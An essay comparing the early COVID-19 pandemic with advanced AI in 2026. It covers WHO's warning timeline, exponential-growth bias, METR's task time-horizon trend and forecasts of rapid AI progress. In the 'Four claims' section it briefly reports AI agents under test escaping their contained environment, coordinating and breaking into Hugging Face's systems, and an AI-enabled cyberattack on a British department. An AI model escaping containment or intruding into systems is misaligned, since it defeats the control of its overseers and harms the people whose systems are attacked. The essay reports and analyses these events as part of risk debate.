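# COVID-19 as an analogy for advanced AI: early warning, public attention and the timing of response

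## The pandemic of 2020 and the comparison with AI

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. It reached nearly every country within months and killed millions of people over the next four years. Since 2020, people who work on or write about artificial intelligence have compared the arrival of advanced AI with that of the virus. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across much intellectual work, including systems that companies expect to build but have not built yet.

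People who compare AI to the pandemic usually say that AI is now at a point similar to early 2020, when a danger was growing fast and a few people could see it, but almost everyone else carried on as normal. By the time governments acted, the easier options were gone. Most adults remember the pandemic well enough to find this persuasive at once. But they best remember the closures of March 2020 and the long months afterwards, while the comparison is mostly about the ten weeks before.

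### The first months of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission posted a notice on its website about cases of "viral pneumonia". The China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) found the notice there, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments In WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021). The news report *From outbreak to pandemic* puts the cluster at 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill, in a city of about 11 million people.

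According to the timeline that WHO (2020) published in April, China released the genetic sequence of the virus on 12 January, and officials in Thailand confirmed the first case outside China the next day. On 14 January WHO's technical lead said that the virus might be passing between people to a limited extent, mainly within families, and on 22 January a WHO team back from Wuhan reported evidence that it was. The committee that advises WHO's director-general met that day and the next, but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, WHO's highest alarm. It met again on 30 January and agreed that it was, and the director-general declared the emergency. WHO counted 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide that day, only 82 of them outside China, in 18 countries, so most countries had no confirmed cases when the emergency was declared.

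In February 2020, WHO issued a response plan on the 3rd, gathered more than 400 experts and funders for a research forum on the 11th and 12th, and sent a joint mission to China from the 16th. Most governments did little, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which later reviewed the world's handling of the outbreak, called February a lost month. On 11 March WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". Italy had already put its whole population under lockdown from 10 March. The United Kingdom followed on 23 March, and schools, offices and borders closed across much of the world at about the same time.

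WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The difference consists of COVID-19 deaths that nobody recorded as such and indirect deaths, such as those of patients whose ordinary care was disrupted. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, which WHO attributes to more lethal variants such as Delta and to the strain on health systems. Well over half of the deaths occurred after 2020, when no government could claim to be unaware of the danger, so the inattention of the first ten weeks cannot fully explain the toll.

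### Who compares AI with the pandemic

AI safety researchers drew the comparison early in the pandemic. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020) argued that Western governments had at least a month's warning, mostly wasted it, and might waste the warnings about AI too. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, likened doubts about AI progress to people's disbelief at the early growth of the virus. In his viral February essay *Something big is happening in AI*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020. The New York Times columnist Thomas L. Friedman opened a September 2026 column on AI with a remark President Trump had made about the virus on 10 February 2020. After a cyberattack on a British government department in late November 2026, Neil Lawrence, a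 professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said on the radio that he expected something "potentially as dramatic as Covid" (quoted in Savage Minds, *The Digital Pandemic*).

Other writers draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026), a partisan American opinion piece, calls for a pause on the panic about AI rather than on AI itself. A New York Times essay from the same month, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold in *Gândirea apocaliptică*, treats climate change, COVID-19 and AI as successive alarms. It argues that alarmed people present a rising trend line as the possible fate of humanity and leave out much of the complexity of human life.

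People who accept the comparison disagree about which point in the pandemic corresponds to the present. Shumer placed his readers in February 2020. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that about eight months later an employee of an AI company told a conference in Berkeley that "we are standing roughly in December 2019". The later speaker thus chose a date two months earlier, even though AI had advanced in the meantime. An analogy need not be exact, but the choice of date seems to reflect how uneasy a speaker feels more than anything the speaker has measured.

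### AI at the end of 2026

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shumer estimated that a few hundred researchers at a handful of these companies were shaping the technology's future. New models come out every few months, but they are not better in every way. In early December 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #197*) called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

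The finding that most alarmed safety researchers that autumn came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they concluded that the company was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the better AI can speed up the research again. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

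The finding is less certain than the headline suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also pointed out that, by METR's own account, AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

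Forecasters still shortened their timelines. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Until then, the earliest forecast in the group was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people. Mother Jones calls fears on that timescale an outlier and says the prevailing view, even among the worried, is a few years.

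*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, offers contrary evidence. Naam looked at figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work and found that AI systems there complete much shorter tasks than popular benchmark trends suggest. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October. His findings do not flatly contradict METR's, because he measured the length of tasks and METR estimated the speed of progress. He also used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders have detailed numbers about some companies but only a mostly redacted judgement about another.

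This bears on how suddenly advanced AI will arrive, which researchers discuss as "takeoff". Christiano defined a slow, or gradual, takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and Krakovna uses this definition. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first doubling over a complete four-year period. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas the world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than two decades. Neither kind of takeoff has appeared in world output so far.

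Krakovna was right to confine her comparison to slow takeoff. The pandemic is instructive because there was a period, around February 2020, when the danger was visible and action was still possible. A slow takeoff would have such a period, since weaker AI systems would transform much of the economy first and people could learn from the problems they caused. A fast takeoff might have no such period, in which case we could learn little from the pandemic about responding to warnings, though we might still learn something about preparing before any warning comes.

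### What an analogy can and cannot do

The comparison is an analogy, which is an inference from a familiar case (the source, here the pandemic) to a less familiar one (the target, here AI) based on features they share. If the source had features A, B and C and also turned out to have D, and the target has A, B and C, then the target will probably have D as well.

Medicine often relies on this form of reasoning. Mice and people share much of their physiology, so a drug that cures mice is a sensible candidate for a trial in people. Many such drugs then fail because the illness or the drug works differently in the human body. The resemblance is a good reason to run the trial, but researchers cannot predict the result from it. A difference that weakens a particular inference, as these do, is called a disanalogy. The fact that mice have tails is not a disanalogy for a cancer drug, because it does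 not affect whether the drug will work in people.

The test of any shared feature is whether it produced the outcome in the pandemic and would do so again with AI. A virus spreads by doubling because each infected person infects more than one other, and it slows when people keep apart or when too few are left to infect. The growth of AI has other causes, among them money, computer chips, human research and now apparently AI itself, and it would slow for other reasons. *Postoji nešto što tehnologije umjetne inteligencije dijele s koronavirusom*, a summary of a December 2025 Sky News article on the Croatian site tportal, mentions a shortage of energy for training models as one possible limit. It also notes that COVID-19 was temporary, while AI is spreading into a huge range of human activities. The two can follow the same growth curve for a while, but knowing when the virus slowed is almost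 no help in predicting when AI will.

People choose COVID-19 as an analogy for AI because they know how the pandemic turned out, but they are still trying to find out how AI will turn out. The emergency that WHO declared on 30 January 2020 was the sixth under the International Health Regulations of 2005. None of the first five led to lockdowns covering half the world's population. An analogy with one of those would have nearly the same opening (worried experts, an official alarm and a mostly unconcerned public) but a much milder ending.

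The analogy can still bring to mind a possibility that people would otherwise dismiss, and it suggests what to look for. But whatever it suggests about AI then needs support from evidence specific to AI.

### Four claims in one comparison

Someone who says that AI today is like the virus in February 2020 is usually making four claims at once:

1. AI grows as the virus did, by repeated doubling.
2. The warnings are already visible.
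3. The public and its leaders are ignoring them.
4. Acting late will cost far more than acting early.

In early 2020 all four claims were broadly true, which is why they feel like a single claim. With AI, some can be true while others are false, and some people in this debate already accept one and reject another.

If Naam is right that AI's ability to do real work is growing much more slowly than the famous charts imply, the first claim is doubtful. The second can still hold, because an incident can be a warning whether or not AI capabilities are doubling. On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was attacked and took its online pension and benefit services down as a precaution. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. The public evidence is thin. Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British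 government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone, and that other government statements that day used no stronger word than "suggested". Still, if Burnham is right, the attack is a warning about AI systems that exist today, regardless of how capable next year's systems turn out to be.

Burnham's evidence also shows how the second claim can hold while the third fails, at least in one country, because he did not ignore the warnings. He read the committee passages from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, described AI progress as rapid and accelerating. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that he said the technology had reached a "tipping point" where it could do significant harm, and that he called on nations to agree that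 humans must keep control of it. The evidence from the United States is more mixed. Friedman, who relies on his colleagues' reporting, writes that Trump calls the fear of mass extinction from AI a "hoax" because he worries that a slowdown in AI would crash the market. Yet Pariser observed that the most discussed AI incident of the summer had registered with people far outside the field, and that Americans in general were not enthusiastic about AI.

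"Ignoring" can mean failing to notice or failing to act. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but METR found that Anthropic was speeding up during the same weeks. If this was a failure, it was a failure to act, because Amodei had already noticed the problem.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects a different part of the argument. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he takes AI's abilities seriously, and he has at times argued that something like general intelligence may already be here. But he considers AI about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow. He can therefore accept that AI is growing rapidly and still see no catastrophe that early action would avert. He also disputes what counts as a warning.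 In July 2026, AI agents being tested left the closed environment meant to hold them, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made a strong impression on people in the field, but Kaplan does not think it should make anyone worry about extinction. People can agree on all the facts of the incident and still disagree about whether it was an early case of something larger.

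The fourth claim matters most for policy, and it depends on the first less than people suppose. With a virus, the link is simple arithmetic. If infections double every few days, a government that waits one doubling time before acting faces about twice as many infections, and more infections mean more deaths. With AI, the thing that doubles is some measure of ability, and a model that can do tasks twice as long does not do twice the damage. But delay can be ruinous even without any doubling if the harm is irreversible.

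The claim also depends on how much acting early would cost. The measures Krakovna had in mind for 2020, protective equipment and testing capacity, were cheap and would have been useful in almost any epidemic. Some proposals for AI are similar. Friedman wants the United States and China to work together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet, and a better-defended grid is worth having even if all the attackers are human. Halting development of the strongest models would be far more expensive, and its value depends much more on the forecasts being right.

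## Growth by doubling and why people underestimate it

The claim that AI is growing as the virus did is about the shape of the growth curve, and a little algebra makes it precise enough to check.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it has already become. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is d, then after a time t it has reached

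N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

If infections double every three days, 100 become 200 after three days, 3,200 after fifteen and about 102,000 after thirty. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives two shortcuts for calculating this growth. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000, and something that grows by x% a week takes roughly 72/x weeks to double. The second rule also works for days. Few people would guess that growth of 26% a day means doubling almost exactly every three days.

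Nothing physical keeps doubling forever. The simplest equation for growth with a limit is the logistic one:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed at which N grows, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while N is still small. When N is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to dN/dt = rN, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. As N approaches K, the bracket falls towards zero and growth stops. N grows fastest when it is half of K.

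This is why the two curves look alike early on. Suppose 1,000 people have a virus that doubles every three days and can infect at most a million people. After fifteen days the exponential formula gives 32,000 infections and the logistic one gives about 31,000. If the ceiling is ten million instead, the logistic figure is about 31,900. No health ministry counts infections that accurately, so someone with only those fifteen days of data could not tell which ceiling applied, or whether there was one. By day thirty the figures differ widely, at about 506,000 infections under the lower ceiling, 929,000 under the higher one and 1,024,000 with none.

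An epidemic cannot grow forever because the virus needs new people to infect. If each case infects 2.5 others when nobody is immune, it will infect about 1.25 once half the population is immune, and fewer than one once more than 60% is. From that point each round of infections is smaller than the last. Real epidemic curves differ from the logistic in detail, partly because people recover, but their growth ends for the same reason. Epidemiologists could therefore say in January 2020 that the growth would end, and roughly why, without knowing when.

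### Experiments with the virus

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by judging it as if it were roughly linear. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, with abstract numbers and with duckweed spreading over a pond. The bias persists when researchers pay people for correct answers, and even people with mathematical training show it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) review this work in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* and add that people who know least about exponential growth tend to be especially confident in their forecasts.

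The three psychologists then ran their own experiments on Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. So they had noticed that there were a lot of infections, but not how fast the number was climbing. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals did.

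In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence note explaining that the virus spreads faster each day, that many people wrongly imagine a steady pace, and that the number of US patients was doubling every three days. Those who read it made guesses that curved upwards more, though the note only partly corrected the error. They also supported social distancing more than the other half did.

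In the third experiment, participants learned the current number of infections and its doubling time, then estimated the number fifteen days later. Half gave only that estimate. The other half worked forward three days at a time, making four intermediate estimates first, and their final estimates were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as large. Both groups had enough information to calculate the answer, since infections would double five times in fifteen days, a 32-fold increase, but only the second group was prompted to work through the doublings. Support for distancing and lockdown was again higher in that group, and a statistical analysis suggested that their larger estimates accounted for the difference.

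The evidence for the effects on support is weaker than the evidence for the effects on the estimates. In each experiment, chance alone would produce a difference in support that large about once in forty or fifty tries. Lammers and colleagues also asked people for their opinions just after correcting them, and did not check whether anyone stayed at home a week later.

How growth is presented affects how much people underestimate it. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated an epidemic less when they were told how long cases took to double than when they were told the growth rate. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, gave an international online sample several weeks of real case data and asked for a forecast. Participants who saw the data as raw numbers showed less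 bias than those who saw a graph. This is a slight problem for the debate about AI, in which people rely mainly on one graph to persuade others.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that people with the bias complied less with WHO's safety advice. That is a correlation, and a survey in four countries found that people's level of worry predicted whether they complied, while their understanding of exponential growth did not. Both results can be right if a third factor, such as trust in scientists, makes people in some places both better informed and more careful. But they leave it doubtful that teaching the public about exponents would have changed much in February 2020, since fear may have been what led people to comply.

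Another limit of the experiments matters more for AI. They tested arithmetic, and people who are good at arithmetic can still forecast badly. US infections rose to about 200,000 during March 2020. Someone who then assumed ten more doublings, at three days each, would have expected over 200 million by the end of April. The official count by then was about one million, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 200. Four weeks earlier, people who used the same method had been right when almost everyone around them was wrong.

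### Schrittwieser's argument and METR's chart

The "again" in the title of Julian Schrittwieser's September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, refers to COVID-19. He recalled that politicians and commentators kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious. He thought people were repeating the error with AI. They see a model make mistakes in writing a program and conclude that AI will never do such work well, although a few years earlier it could not do it at all. They judge AI by what it can do now and ignore how fast it is improving, much as the participants did in the first of the psychologists' experiments. Schrittwieser advised looking at the trend and extending it. According to the description of a later interview with him, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, task length is doubling every three to four months,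 which points to agents that can work a full day on their own by 2026 and match experts across many fields by 2027.

The trend he had in mind comes from METR, and for many people it is the main evidence that AI grows exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the measure "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

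METR introduced the measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times them. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results. If p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

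p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. That is its 50% time horizon. (Statisticians call this curve logistic too, but it describes one model across many tasks and has nothing to do with growth levelling off.)

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. METR rejects the second interpretation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. An AI also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task as long as its horizon. When METR first measured GPT-5's horizon, it was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had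 mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks, up from 170. The new estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The last column of this table is simple arithmetic on METR's figures.

| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
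|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (over 6 months) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (over 4 months) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17-fold |

METR rounds the longest of these to seven months, the figure it first published. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, it was 109 days on the older set and 89 days on the new one, mainly because the new set gave early models shorter horizons and recent models longer ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which would make growth since 2024 somewhat slower than the January estimate.

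On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still growing exponentially, and the usual doubling time is four months. This figure is close to METR's own for models since 2023 and is now the one people quote most.

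Schrittwieser's forecast of a full working day has done well if measured by the length of task a model completes half the time. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached about sixteen hours on that measure in May 2026, although METR considers anything longer than that unreliable. At an 80% success rate, the same model managed only about four hours on Naam's reading of the chart. These hours measure human effort on tidy tasks, which is not quite what most people would understand by an agent that works a full day on its own.

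### Three weeks of a virus and a year of legislation

Suppose a government waits three weeks before acting on a virus that doubles every three days. That is seven doublings, so the government faces 128 times as many infections as at the start. Now suppose a parliament takes a year to pass a law on AI while the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months. That is three doublings, so the models at the end of the year can handle tasks eight times as long as those at the start. A law drafted with two-hour tasks in mind would apply to models that can handle sixteen-hour tasks.

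AI is growing much more slowly than the virus did. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it needs 28 months to grow as much as the virus grew in three weeks, and a three-week delay adds only about 13% to it. That rate does not justify the urgency of mid-March 2020, when days counted. But a government can issue a stay-at-home order overnight, while it can seldom write a good law in a month, so the speed of growth has to be judged by how many doublings occur while a decision is being made. If legislation takes a year, the time horizon doubles three times, or four on METR's fastest figure, which is still a lot.

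Another difference is that an infection is a harm in itself, whereas task length measures an ability. Eight times the task length might mean no additional harm if the extra ability goes into accounting software, or far more than eight times the harm if it lets an agent carry out an attack from beginning to end for the first time. How much harm an ability causes depends on who uses the models, what safeguards are in place and how well other people defend themselves. METR's chart shows none of these factors, and they cannot be inferred from a doubling time.

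### What the vertical axis measures

A doubling in infections is easy to interpret, even when governments count them badly, because two hundred infections are twice as many as a hundred. It is much less clear that an AI with a two-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it makes no sense to call AI progress exponential without a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. If he is right, whether AI is growing exponentially depends partly on the choice of units. The time horizon curves steeply upward on a graph, but its logarithm, which is an equally legitimate measure, rises in a straight line for the same models. Infections don't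 have this problem because they have a natural unit, the infected person.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of 60. Models crossed the easy range in those years, so some of their growth was easier to achieve than it looked. The later growth, from one hour to many, is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

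The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Similarly, if a country finds only one infection in ten, its case total is far too low, but its doubling time is right as long as it keeps finding one in ten. The doubling time becomes wrong if that share changes, as when testing expands. METR's chart could have a similar problem if stronger professionals did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

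A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually mark the answers. Using the companies' own data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart would give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If ability at real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or less than two years. Naam's main complaint is that ability at real work grows more slowly than that.

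OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses another measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without help. It estimates that for research tasks of two to four hours, this share doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Another doubling would bring it to 92%, leaving little room for further growth. The share has to level off as it approaches 100%, even if the AI keeps improving just as fast.

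In its November update, METR tried to test models on work that a computer cannot grade. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so the doubling does not yet extend to everything a researcher does.

### Whether the doublings will continue

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the habit of extending a curve too far the "trillion pound baby fallacy". He used the phrase in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR's chart reached sixteen hours. A baby of seven and a half pounds may double its weight in its first four months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. Marcus expects AI to run into limits too, perhaps in energy or chips, or perhaps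 because companies have concentrated on software, where a program can check the answer, and the same methods will work less well elsewhere. He also objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that unreliability has always been the main weakness of these systems.

He is surely right that the doublings will end, but we can infer very little from that about when. We have seen adults, so we know that babies stop growing, and we understand contagion, so we know that epidemics end. Nobody has seen AI reach its limit. METR did not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is visible. The example of the two epidemics with ceilings of one and ten million shows the same thing. A chart that cannot reveal a ceiling is not evidence that the ceiling is near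 or far away.

Better evidence would have to come from the causes of the growth, which for AI are investment, chips, data and research. Each of these can run short separately. For example, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis from early in the year, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. While this training took up, say, 1% of a company's computing budget, the company could increase it tenfold by shifting money from other uses. Once it takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The analysis therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Of the arguments about AI's growth, this is the closest to the epidemiologist's point that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect.

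Growth could also speed up, as METR found at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, and it credited most of the acceleration to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If money is the cause, growth will slow when investors lose patience. If AI is the cause, better AI raises the growth rate itself, whereas a virus's growth rate falls as infections leave fewer people to infect.

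People who expect the trend to continue also reply to Marcus that sceptics have announced a slowdown before. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, a year before GPT-4, which had a horizon of three and a half minutes. Marcus answers that the essay was about the limits of simply making models larger, and that much of the recent progress comes from giving them tools such as code interpreters. That may be true, but it does not help anyone who took the essay as a reason to expect little from AI. The record supports some distrust of confident claims that a wall is close, but it does not show that there is no wall. Forecasts of fast progress can be wrong too. By Naam's count, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do by more than a hundredfold.

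Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, because people forget how badly they failed to imagine exponential growth. The advice applies equally to people who overestimated it. Forecasters have already written down some predictions about AI, including a slowdown by the end of 2027 and expert-level AI across many fields in the same year.

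## From first detection to official alarm

The longest delays in early 2020 came after the warning had reached WHO. WHO learned of the outbreak one day after Wuhan alerted its hospitals, but took another month to declare an emergency. Most governments then waited nearly six more weeks before they did much. People who say that warnings about AI are going unheeded in the same way need to specify which delay they mean, because the delays had different causes and only some have a counterpart in AI.

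### The warning chain in 2020

Nearly all the dates in this table come from *COVID-19*, the 2021 report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. WHO's member states asked for the independent review in May 2020, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired it.

| Date | Step | Days since the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a patient's sample to a private laboratory | 0 |
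| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts the city's hospitals | 6 |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak | 7 |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments | 12 |
| 11 January | The genome of the virus becomes public | 18 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes between people | 27 |
| 22 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree | 29 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | 37 |
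| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 78 |

The doctors sent the sample because a pneumonia patient was not responding to the usual treatments. Commercial sequencing found signs of a coronavirus similar to the one that caused SARS, which killed 774 people in 2003. Many but not all of the early patients had been to the Huanan Seafood Market. In one family, the woman had been there and her husband and son had not, but all three had similar patterns on their chest scans. So by the end of December doctors had some evidence, though not conclusive, that the virus passed between people.

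Local officials both spread the warning and suppressed it. The health commission alerted hospitals and closed the market, but Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues in a private chat. The Panel praised the clinicians. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* notes that it avoided blaming any single country, although many critics had accused China of reporting too little too late. The Panel had been blunter in its January 2021 progress report, where it thought it was clear that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response*.

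WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December, without having to wait for Wuhan's officials to notify it. That morning, a Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices to hospitals. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the coverage and emailed WHO with questions. ProMED, a website that monitors outbreaks, posted a machine translation of the report, and a surveillance system that scans public sources passed it on to WHO's headquarters. In the afternoon, WHO's China office spotted a bulletin published by Wuhan's health commission, but the other two routes would have alerted WHO that day even without it.

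The chain slowed once it depended on permission. WHO asked for more information on 1 January and received details of the first 44 patients on the 3rd, but it needed China's agreement to send experts to Wuhan. China agreed on 15 January, and the experts arrived on the 20th. The genome was also slow to become public. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January, and a Shanghai centre submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database, on the 5th. The public could see it on the 11th (WHO's own timeline dates China's release to the 12th). For nine days, scientists in China had all or nearly all of the genome, while most of the world's laboratories had no sequence from which to design a test.

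WHO was also cautious about what it told governments. It warned that the virus might pass between people and advised health workers on protecting themselves. The Panel thought WHO could also have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise, since most new respiratory infections of this type spread that way. WHO instead based its advice on the balance of existing evidence, as it had learned to do under its rules, the International Health Regulations.

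Those rules give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it to WHO if it meets two of four conditions: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. But the Panel found that health officials, from the local level upwards, saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. The procedures around an emergency declaration were also designed more to prevent needless restrictions on trade and travel than to prompt countries to act. The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when the committee first met and was divided. Confirmed cases rose from 830 on 23 January to 7,818, by WHO's count, on 30 January, though part of that increase probably came from more testing.

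### Knowing and not acting

A warning system can fail because the people with authority find out too late, or because they find out in time and do little. Both happened to some extent in the first two months of 2020, but the second failure caused far more delay. WHO heard about the outbreak within a week of the first sample. After it declared an international public health emergency, 41 days passed before it called the outbreak a pandemic, and many countries began concerted action only around then.

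The Panel gave two reasons why WHO's highest alert had prompted so few governments to act. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while they were unsure how bad it would be, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. The regulations also do not require any country to act on a declaration. Many governments apparently did not even realise that WHO had no higher alert to issue. They pressed WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that the regulations do not use.

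This makes the eight days between 22 and 30 January less important than they look. Health Policy Watch counted them as another critical week lost, and an earlier alarm might have been much more useful to the few countries that did respond. But the governments that waited for weeks after 30 January probably wouldn't have acted faster if the alarm had come eight days sooner, with fewer foreign cases to justify it.

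Failing to act also made detection worse. In the first weeks, many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Most of the cases they found were therefore in travellers from China, which made the outbreak look imported when the virus may already have been spreading locally. Governments that wanted to wait could use these figures to justify doing so.

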